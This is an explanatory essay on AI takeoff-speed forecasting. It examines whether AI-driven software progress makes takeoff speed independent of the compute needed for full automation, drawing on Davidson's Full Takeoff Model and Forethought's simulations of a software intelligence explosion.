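# Does AI-driven software progress make takeoff speed independent of the compute needed for full automation?

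## Compute requirements, software progress and takeoff speed

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest part of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it, and then to abilities far beyond those of people. Forecasters' serious estimates of how long it will last range from a few months to more than a decade.

Some of the most detailed attempts to estimate how long takeoff will last start from the amount of computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. In these models, the more computation this takes, the later such AI arrives and the slower the takeoff. But the models also include a feedback loop that might remove this relationship, in which AI systems help improve AI software and the better software makes them more capable of improving it further. If this feedback is strong enough, takeoff could be fast even if the computation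 needed is enormous and full automation is far off.

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder of AI research. Several of the report's terms sound like everyday words but have narrower meanings.

### Training compute

A language model is essentially a huge list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer has the model predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Adjusting one parameter once takes a few additions and multiplications, but the largest models have trillions of parameters, and training repeats the process over trillions of words, as Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) explains. A model's training compute is the total number of operations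 used to train it.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and decimals. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* also uses FLOPS, with a final S, for the number of such operations per second, which is a rate rather than an amount. Forecasters write these large amounts in powers of ten. For example, 1e27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros, and each extra zero is one order of magnitude (OOM).

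AI companies seldom publish how much compute they use to train their largest models, so outsiders estimate it. If they know something about the hardware, they multiply the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. If they know something about the model instead, they can use the rule of thumb in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) that training a standard dense network takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text would need around 6e23 FLOP.

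OpenAI used nearly 1e27 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, according to the newest public estimate, which Info Data attributes to the research institute Epoch AI. Internazionale gives figures of 1.8e19 FLOP for GPT-1 (2018) and 2.1e25 for GPT-4 (2023). Other recent models seem to have used a similar amount of training compute to Astra. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. A rough calculation in the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* gives 1.3e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, assuming that about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips (or their equivalent) ran for three months at 40% of their top speed.

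These numbers are approximate. When neither hardware nor model size is public, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores. *Models over 1e25 FLOP* reports that these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI checked them against models with known compute. An error of that size matters little here, because the gaps in this debate are factors of a thousand or a billion.

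Training compute in this sense covers only the final run that produces the finished model. It excludes the experiments researchers run beforehand, which can use more compute than the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI likely used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller.

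### Software progress and effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, such as better network designs, training procedures and methods for choosing model size. Software progress is the combined effect of these improvements, usually measured as the factor by which they cut the compute needed for a given capability. If a task that took 1e24 FLOP one year takes 5e23 the next, software has doubled. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark result halved every 9 to 16 months.

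Effective compute folds this into a single number. It is physical compute multiplied by the level of software, with software in some base year set to 1. Since a developer buys physical compute with money, the effective compute of the largest training run has three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve, and companies are spending more on a single training run. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its exponential growth rate is the sum of theirs. If software efficiency doubles in a year, a dollar buys 40% more FLOP and budgets double, effective compute rises to 5.6 times its previous level (2 × 1.4 × 2).

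*GATE* points out that a better algorithm raises the output of every chip already in place, whereas a better chip helps only those who buy it. Software is therefore the only one of these factors that can grow quickly without new factories, power stations or data centres.

The compute requirement is the training compute needed, *with 2020 algorithms*, to produce AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The definition specifies the year because better software reduces the number of physical operations needed, so a figure such as "1e30 FLOP" is ambiguous without a date. Fixing the algorithms also separates how difficult the goal is from how fast the field is moving towards it. Software progress then increases the supply of effective compute without changing the requirement.

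Davidson uses "2020 algorithms" to describe a scenario in which the experts of 2020 receive the new quantity of compute and have two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. The term does not mean running a 2020 program unchanged on a vastly larger computer. His median for the requirement is 1e36 FLOP, from a very wide distribution. He adopted that distribution from an earlier forecast, *Bio Anchors*, which drew on comparisons with biology.

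How far away is 1e36? At 2020 software, money alone could not get there. *GATE* puts an H100 chip at about $30,000 and around 3e22 FLOP in a year of work, or roughly 1e18 FLOP per dollar. At that price 1e36 FLOP would need $1e18 worth of chips running for a year, which is ten thousand times the annual output of the world economy. But suppose that software has become a million times better than in 2020. Each physical operation now counts for a million, and a run of 1e30 physical FLOP meets the requirement (1e30 × 1e6 = 1e36). The chips for that would cost about a trillion dollars, before buildings and electricity and before the price rises that such an order would cause. Other combinations do equally well:

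| Software level (2020 = 1) | Physical FLOP that meets a requirement of 1e36 | Size relative to GPT-6 Astra's run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e36 | about a billion times |
| 1,000 | 1e33 | about a million times |
| 1,000,000 | 1e30 | about a thousand times |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1e27 | about the same |

Past trends give a rough idea of how long the combination in the row with a million would take. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a thousandfold increase over Astra takes a little over four years. The training compute of OpenAI's own flagship models has grown more slowly, roughly threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra, and at that pace the same increase would take about six years. A millionfold improvement in software is about twenty doublings, which at 9 to 16 months each takes between 15 and 27 years from 2020.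 Software would therefore take longer than compute if it kept to its past pace. The dispute is about whether AI systems that do research could change that pace.

Measuring progress in effective compute has several weaknesses. *GATE* concedes that a single software number hides how the gain from an algorithm varies with the scale of the training run. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a small model might help a huge one much more, or not at all. Effective compute also leaves out the supply and quality of training data. And the framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for full automation with 2020 algorithms, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. If full automation needs a new kind of algorithm, there is no meaningful number for the compute requirement. These objections weaken precise dates more than they weaken the comparison between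 worlds where full automation is near and worlds where it is far. But the last objection is more serious, because progress would then depend on discoveries that no growth curve describes.

### Full automation

Full automation is the point at which AI can perform all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals and there is enough computing power to run it in their place. A model only has to be trained once, and copying it costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs its own compute (inference compute). A company could have a model that equals any accountant, engineer or translator, but only enough chips to do the work of a small fraction of the people in those jobs worldwide.

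Compute used to run a model can also partly replace compute used to train it, because a model solves harder problems when it can think longer or make many attempts. *GATE* reviews evidence that one or two OOMs of extra inference compute can replace about one OOM of training compute, but that this substitution stops working after a few OOMs. A single number therefore makes the compute requirement look more exact than it is.

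Davidson uses "cognitive task" broadly, to cover anything a person could in principle do remotely as well as the mental part of manual jobs. For a plumber, this includes interpreting what they see under the sink but not turning the wrench. One general system could reach the milestone, or many narrow systems could reach it together.

Automated AI research means AI doing all the work of the human researchers at an AI company. This is a smaller achievement than full automation and may come well before it, because the work happens on computers and doesn't involve most of the economy's tasks. Davidson's simulations give weight to the possibility that AI research and development is much easier to automate than the general economy. If so, AI will have taken over most of that research by the time it can do a fifth of everyone else's cognitive work. The order matters because the feedback from AI to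 better AI software requires automating AI researchers, but not workers in the rest of the economy.

Neither milestone requires AI to have been adopted. Davidson counts a task as one that AI could "readily" automate if organisations would profit from automating it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Under this definition, a hospital that keeps AI away from its patient records for a decade does not delay full automation. His framework leaves out the lag between developing a system and deploying it, so someone who looked only at employment or output figures might see a slow takeoff where he would record a fast one.

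### Before and after full automation

Writers have used "takeoff" for two different periods. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson mainly measures an earlier period, because he thinks more of the disagreement is about that period.

Takeoff before full automation is the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson acknowledges that the starting point is somewhat arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% the transformation would already be well under way. About half of a world product of some $100 trillion goes to labour, so AI at the 20% level could add around $10 trillion a year. Davidson's median estimate for the interval is three years, with a 10%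 chance that it is less than about four months and a 10% chance that it is more than twenty years.

Takeoff after full automation is the time between full automation and AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is that this would take less than a year, mainly because full automation would multiply the labour going into AI software more than tenfold.

The answer may differ for takeoff before and after full automation. Takeoff before full automation ends, more or less by definition, when effective compute reaches the requirement, so a higher requirement means effective compute has to grow further. After full automation, the requirement can affect takeoff speed only through its effect on conditions at that point, such as how many chips the world has built and how much room for better software remains. AI-driven research could quite possibly make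 the later interval short at every requirement and still leave the earlier one long when the requirement is high.

A low compute requirement for full automation may be the main reason to expect a fast takeoff, or AI-driven software progress may be able to produce one at any requirement.

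## Why a low requirement is expected to make takeoff fast

The main argument that a low requirement makes takeoff fast comes from a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson (2023) developed it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and researchers at Epoch AI wrote the code. The simulation extends *Bio Anchors*, which forecast only when very capable AI would arrive, by adding an economic model of the years leading up to it.

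Behind the simulation is a simple division:

takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ growth of effective compute per year

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and that needed for AI that can do 20% of them. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years to cross. A low requirement for full automation narrows the gap and, for a separate reason, also makes effective compute grow faster.

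### The distance

Davidson's best guess is a gap of 4 OOMs, from 1e32 effective FLOP for AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to 1e36 for AI that can do them all. He finds anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible because the evidence is limited and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about 5 OOMs. Data on human brains point to a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with roughly 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points if the pattern held that far, which he admits is a heroic assumption. A network ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times the training compute, so this evidence implies a gap of about 2 OOMs.

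The gap may also be narrower if it is inconvenient to reorganise a job around AI that can do only half of it, because employers would then get little use out of AI until it could do nearly everything. On the other hand, some work may require training on tasks that last months instead of seconds, which alone could add more than 5 orders of magnitude.

The compute requirement limits how large the gap can be. In 2023 Davidson thought that even a training run of 1e27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest at the time, would not produce AI at the 20% level. If he was right, the 20% level takes more than 1e27, so the gap is less than 9 OOMs if the requirement is 1e36, less than 4 if it is 1e31 and less than 2 if it is 1e29.

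A high requirement allows a wide gap but doesn't guarantee one. AI might need 1e36 FLOP to automate all tasks and 1e35 to automate the first fifth, in which case takeoff would come late but still be short. Davidson thinks wide gaps are more likely when the requirement is high, and he gave the two a moderate correlation in his simulations. The firmer claim is that a low requirement rules out a slow takeoff, at least within the model. Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless he set the requirement to 1e38 FLOP or higher.

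### The speed

The second effect depends on how developers divide up the world's AI chips. Davidson models spending on the largest training run as world spending on AI computing multiplied by the share that goes into that run. He expects world spending to double about every three years, partly because chip factories take years to build. The share can grow much faster, about threefold a year by his guess, because a developer can raise it by buying or reassigning existing chips.

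This can't go on for long, since no one can use more than all the chips in the world. In 2023 he put the remaining room at 3 to 4 orders of magnitude and expected it to shrink to 1 or 2 by 2030. If full automation is easy and comes early, developers are still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, and one of them can cross much of the gap just by using more of the existing chips. If it comes late, developers have probably already used up that room.

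In Davidson's hand calculation, halving the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 cuts takeoff time by around two-thirds, even if AI contributes nothing to research. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and about 0.4 afterwards. With a 4-OOM gap, the rising share covers 1 OOM, and the other factors take about eight years to cover the remaining 3. With a 2-OOM gap, the rising share again covers 1 OOM, leaving only 1 for the other factors, and takeoff lasts two to three years.

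### From eight years to three

The full simulation adds AI's own contribution. At each step it does the following:

1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It uses that figure to work out which fraction of tasks AI can perform, and checks whether there are enough chips to run AI in place of the people who do them.
3. It adds the AI labour to the human labour in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, and calculates how much each advances.
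4. It starts again with better software, better chips and a larger economy.

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, after which research budgets grow faster.

With a 4-OOM gap and his best guesses for everything else, takeoff lasts about five years in the simulation. Without AI's help, it would last about twelve, so automation shortens takeoff by about seven years. The eight years from the hand calculation is the wrong baseline for measuring this effect, because that calculation leaves out delays and bottlenecks that the simulation includes.

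Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the simulation 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. He drew the requirement from the *Bio Anchors* distribution and the other inputs from ranges between a slow-takeoff value and a fast-takeoff value. He discarded combinations in which the AI of the time could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out wide gaps when the requirement was low, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about four years. In some simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up research when takeoff begins. This shortens the median takeoff by another year, to about three years.

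### Two distributions for the requirement

Some people thought a median of 1e36 FLOP was high even in 2023, so Davidson repeated the analysis with a distribution centred on about 1e31. The takeoff figures below include only simulations that reach full automation by 2100.

| | Median requirement about 1e36 | Median requirement about 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
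| **Takeoff in years, all cognitive tasks** | | |
| 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| **Takeoff in years, research on AI software and chips** | | |
| 10th percentile | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Median | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 90th percentile | 14.6 | 9.1 |

So a requirement a hundred thousand times lower brings full automation forward by nine or ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 14 months. The 14-month change is modest compared with the spread within the first column, where takeoff lasts less than ten months at the 10th percentile and more than twelve years at the 90th. It isn't large even compared with the differences between write-ups of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, an online guide to the equations, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median arrival of 2045.

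The two medians probably understate how much the requirement matters. Each column covers a wide range of requirements, so part of the spread within a column comes from the requirement. Also, at least a tenth of the simulations in the first column don't reach full automation before 2100. The takeoff figures exclude these simulations, which probably have the highest requirements. The slowest takeoffs fit the ceiling argument better than the medians do, since the 90th percentile falls by half, from 12.5 years to 6.1.

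The lower half of the table measures takeoff from AI that could automate 20% of AI research to AI that could automate all of it. Takeoff looks slower by this measure because it includes the slow early period before AI has taken over most of the research.

The requirement also matters much less by this measure. The median falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7, and the 10th percentile rises slightly. A low requirement still removes some of the slowest takeoffs, but the fast ones are about as fast as before. This may be because when AI arrives early, the world has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Davidson raises that possibility for the period after full automation when the requirement is below 1e28 FLOP.

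The full *Takeoff speeds report* also considers another measure, the time it takes for economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Davidson gives such measures less weight because shortages of machines and buildings could hold back output long after AI can do the cognitive work.

### AI-driven software progress is already in the model

Davidson also tested the inputs one at a time, moving each from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value and leaving the others at his best guess. He ranks them as follows by their importance for takeoff speed:

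1. the compute requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much research effort goes to waste when more people work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how far the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking by a trained model can replace training compute

The returns to software research rank fourth. His best guess is that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields 1.25 doublings of software. But the third through sixth inputs all affect how strongly AI research feeds back into better AI. The requirement matters more than any one of them, and we can't tell from the ranking whether it matters more than all four together.

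An early reviewer of the report raised a related problem in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Varying one input while holding the others at their defaults can mislead if that input's effect depends on the others' values. The reviewer asked Davidson to measure how pairs of inputs interact. Whether takeoff depends on the requirement turns partly on one such interaction, because the requirement might matter less when the returns to software research are high. The published ranking doesn't show whether it does.

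Adding AI-driven software progress to a compute-based forecast isn't enough to make takeoff independent of the requirement. The Full Takeoff Model includes such progress, and the requirement still matters most. One reason is that software progress speeds up sharply only near the end. In the median simulation, software doubles every 2.9 years ten years before full automation, every 2.4 years five years before, and every 1.2 years two years before. The doubling time falls to about ten weeks only in the last year or so. By then AI has crossed most of the gap, and a wider gap would already have taken longer to cross.

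Davidson's main measure of takeoff stops at full automation, just as this feedback becomes strongest. Two simulations could therefore have very different takeoffs by this measure but equally fast software progress afterwards.

### Objections to the model

The ceiling limits how much effective compute separates the two levels of AI, but not how many years separate them. Suppose AI learns a fifth of the world's tasks from text that already exists, and the rest require records of expert work that no one has collected. Takeoff could then be slow even though the compute requirement is low. The model can't produce this case because training data is not one of its inputs. Davidson lists the omission among the model's limitations and says it could make takeoff either slower or faster. I think this omission is the most serious problem for the claim that a low requirement rules out a slow takeoff.

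The reviewer mainly objected to the evidence for the gap between the economic tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. Comparisons within one skill, such as between weak and strong players of the board game Go, provide little evidence of its size. Comparisons between people or between language benchmarks give only a minimum, since the full economy is more varied. Davidson combined several of these figures into a middle estimate. The reviewer would have used the largest minimum instead, which would widen the gap and slow takeoff. The gap and the requirement would still be linked, though, because a wide gap is incompatible with a low requirement. Evidence for a minimum gap of 6 OOMs, say, would also be evidence that the requirement is high.

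Another of the reviewer's objections would weaken the link between a low requirement and a fast takeoff. Davidson's single software number doesn't account for the size of the training run. The reviewer compared transformers, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Extrapolated from 1e24 FLOP to 1e36, the advantage would be about 150 times larger than the model allows for. Three more such advances would bring the error to a factor of several million. Training runs would be far larger in a world with a high requirement, so the effect would be largest there. The extrapolation covers twelve orders of magnitude from a single pair of designs, so the number isn't very reliable, but the direction of the effect seems plausible to me.

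Substituting inference compute for training compute also narrows the difference between high-requirement and low-requirement worlds. Davidson's best guesses imply that a world able to train AI with 1e36 FLOP would have enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of it. He estimates that substituting some of this inference compute might lower the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and adds that this saves more years when the requirement is higher. The reviewer thought the default settings should include this substitution.

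The model also assumes that AI improves smoothly as inputs grow. The reviewer expected that some new trick might take AI "over the finish line" within a few years, and that no measure of efficiency would capture it. Such a jump could cross even a wide gap quickly. Davidson put the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* argues that models like those of 2020 lack a capacity for abstraction, and that AI can't take over safety-critical jobs until someone discovers how to supply it. The evidence it cites is from 2022 and 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models. But if AI does need such a discovery, takeoff can't happen until someone makes it, however low the compute requirement.

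No one has really tested the model as a whole. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the next ten years, but conceded that Davidson had partly fitted its inputs to those years. The reviewer also compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. I trust the direction of the model's results more than the specific numbers of years it gives.

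### What has changed since 2023

Compute and software have both grown faster than Davidson assumed. He deliberately chose a cautious software doubling time of 2.5 years, while the benchmark studies in *GATE* found 9 to 16 months. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, so physical compute alone has matched the fastest growth in effective compute in his hand calculation. With software included, effective compute has grown by around 1 OOM a year.

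If that pace lasted, a 4-OOM gap would take about four years to cross without any help from AI, and a 2-OOM gap would take about two. Takeoff would be faster whatever the compute requirement, but the 4-OOM gap would still take twice as long to cross.

The upper limit on the gap has also fallen. GPT-6 Astra's training run used nearly 1e27 physical FLOP, which six years of software progress at the rates in *GATE* would raise to between 2e28 and 3e29 effective FLOP. If AI at that level still can't readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, the gap must be smaller than about 7 OOMs for a requirement of 1e36, or about 2 OOMs for a requirement of 1e31.

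Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that the premises of *Bio Anchors* had held up very well but that its conclusion was still twenty years too late. A LessWrong reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, attributes the error to the compute requirement of 1e36. Its author calls the requirement the hard part of the forecast and thinks Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Bio Anchors*, got it seriously wrong.

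The implications for takeoff speed depend on which part of Cotra's forecast was wrong. If she underestimated only how fast compute and software would grow, full automation comes sooner, but the gap could still be wide. If she overestimated the compute requirement, the second column of the table is more accurate, and its median takeoff is 1.7 years.

Some newer models estimate the requirement from benchmark trends instead of from the brain. One such trend is the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The models assume a task length that would amount to full automation of programming, extend the trend to that length and use the effective compute at that point as the requirement. The estimate therefore rests on a guess about how far the trend will continue rather than a guess about biology. This approach also shifts attention from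 full automation to automated AI research.

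## The software-only feedback loop and when it accelerates

Once AI can do all the work of an AI company's researchers, software can keep improving without any new chips. The loop runs like this:

1. The company uses some of its chips to run AI researchers.
2. They find better algorithms, training methods and ways of using a trained model.
3. With the better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or faster and more capable ones.
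4. The enlarged workforce looks for the next improvement.

Each round of software progress adds research labour but also uses up the easier discoveries. If the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If the difficulty outweighs the extra labour, the doublings get further apart and progress fades.

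*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy example to show when software progress speeds up and when it slows down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers instead, two researchers finish them in six weeks. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In general, progress speeds up if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

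### The condition

The same reasoning works as an equation. Let A be the level of software and E the research effort going into it:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ reflects the loss from having many researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.6, it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, the same effort produces about 16% less growth after each doubling of software.

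While people do the research, E depends on hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A. This is partly a matter of definition, because Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Replacing E with A gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research, is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long.

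Before automation, if human research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast, so it doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from past data.

The table shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. The right-hand column uses λ = 0.3 to account for heavy losses from parallel work and for experiments that also need computing power.

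| Returns (r) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 1.09 times as long |
| 1 | the same | the same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 0.97 times as long |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 0.87 times as long |

So r determines whether progress speeds up, but λ strongly affects how sharply. Eth and Davidson's examples assume that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year.

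This condition doesn't include the compute requirement for full automation. If λ and β are the same in a world where the requirement is 1e31 FLOP and in one where it is 1e36, the loop accelerates in both or in neither. But the condition only covers the period after AI has taken over the research. It doesn't determine when that period begins, how much further software then has to improve, or whether λ and β would be the same in the two worlds.

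### Eth and Davidson's argument

Eth and Davidson argue that software already improves quickly. The compute needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every 8 months, and the price of running one has halved about every 4 months, although part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about 6 months for software efficiency.

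Their next premise is that automating AI research would add an enormous amount of labour, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. They estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because developers usually divide extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data. A training run with 100 times the compute produces a model about 10 times as large, which needs about 10 times as much compute to run, so the chips that trained it can run about 10 times as many copies.

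This premise is weaker if the first AI researchers think slowly. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They reply that better software would soon close the gap. But at their rate of two doublings a year, closing a thousandfold gap takes five years, so their reply depends on partly automated research having already sped up software progress.

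They infer that the extra labour would suddenly cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to perhaps one or two. They argue that r may well be above 1 when this happens, in which case progress would keep accelerating. They think the historical data favour a value above 1, but once they allow for a fixed supply of chips, their best guess includes values above and below 1. They treat the effect of limited experiment compute as an open question.

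Finally, their argument requires that software still have plenty of room to improve. They see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans evolved to be barely intelligent enough to do science and evolution has had little time to improve on them since. A person also seems to learn with far less computation than AI. They estimate that a human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 1e26.

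Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming the stock of chips stays fixed and people don't intervene to stop the explosion. The jump in labour is easier to defend than the claim that r exceeds 1, and it has large effects by itself. In the example with r at 0.7, the loop dies out, but AI still improves in the first year by what Eth and Davidson consider roughly a recent year's progress from chips, spending and software combined.

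### Training runs that take months

Many software improvements help only after a developer has trained a new model with them, and leading models take about three months to train. If training always took that long, AI researchers could go through at most four generations of models a year, however quickly they came up with ideas.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each software gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, all the runs together take at most eight months, however many there are. If each takes 90% as long, the total is at most 20 months.

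In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. In his starting case, software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, ignoring retraining. With retraining, training runs also have to become twice as fast, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is greater in an extreme case where one doubling of software would have been enough, because retraining raises that to two.

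Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet simulation, and the delay there is much longer. If the AI that automates research took 100 days to train, retraining lengthens the explosion from about 5 months to about 16. If that AI took 30 days to train, retraining roughly doubles the length of the explosion. The delay is longer in the simulation because it begins with a long training run and very fast research, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs on the way to full automation of AI research. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to last less than ten months if training still takes three months when the explosion starts. It could go faster if many of the gains come from changes that don't require a new model, such as better prompts, better tools or cheaper ways to run an existing model.

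The reply is convincing about whether progress would accelerate, but less so about how quickly. Shorter runs are useful only if developers can keep their chips busy during them. Each update in a run builds on the previous one, which limits how much extra chips can shorten the run. Davidson assumes that developers don't reach this limit and concedes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they do. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that it might be impossible to both shorten every run and keep r above 1.

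Training data might be another bottleneck, since today's algorithms could need millions of recorded examples of each job before AI can do it. A Forethought article on the subject concludes that there are probably no data shortages severe enough to stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

### How much progress in a year

An explosion could satisfy the condition and still be modest if it starts slowly or soon reaches the limits of software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI has automated AI research, with the supply of chips held constant. It counts AI research as automated once AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which raises research labour 900-fold.

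Three inputs largely determine the results:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left before software reaches its limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold rise in labour because researchers get in each other's way and the compute for experiments doesn't grow. With Forethought's central values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8 times, and having each think 30 times as fast speeds it up a further 5.5 times, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates implying a speed-up of about 10 when asked for the total directly, and about 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. Forethought chose a lower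 median of 8, partly because less capable AI will already have found some of the easier improvements.

Forethought assumes that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software hits its limits. With the median values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, or about 2 OOMs of training efficiency. Progress speeds up until then and slows down afterwards. The acceleration is small, since each doubling at the start takes only about 3% less time than the one before. In the median case, most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump.

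The distance to the limits has the least evidence of any input. Forethought assumes that the AI that automates research takes 1e28 FLOP to train, which is 4 OOMs more than a human lifetime of learning, and widens this gap to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs. It then adds 4 to 10 OOMs because learning could be more efficient than it is in people. For example, a human brain has about 1e14 connections but, at one data point per second, takes in only about a billion in 30 years. Training a model with that balance between size and data would be very inefficient, and a better balance might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 100,000. People also spend much of their time learning things unrelated to their work, often from poor material.

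These factors are mostly guesses, and some of them may overlap. The largest documented gain that Forethought cites is 2 OOMs in three years, for GPT-2-level models. The estimate also depends on the size of the training run. By the same reasoning, if automating AI research took 1e30 FLOP instead of 1e28, software would start 2 OOMs further from its limits.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges and measured the results in years of total AI progress at the recent pace. It assumed software has been responsible for half of that progress, so three years of AI progress in one year means six years of software progress.

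| AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

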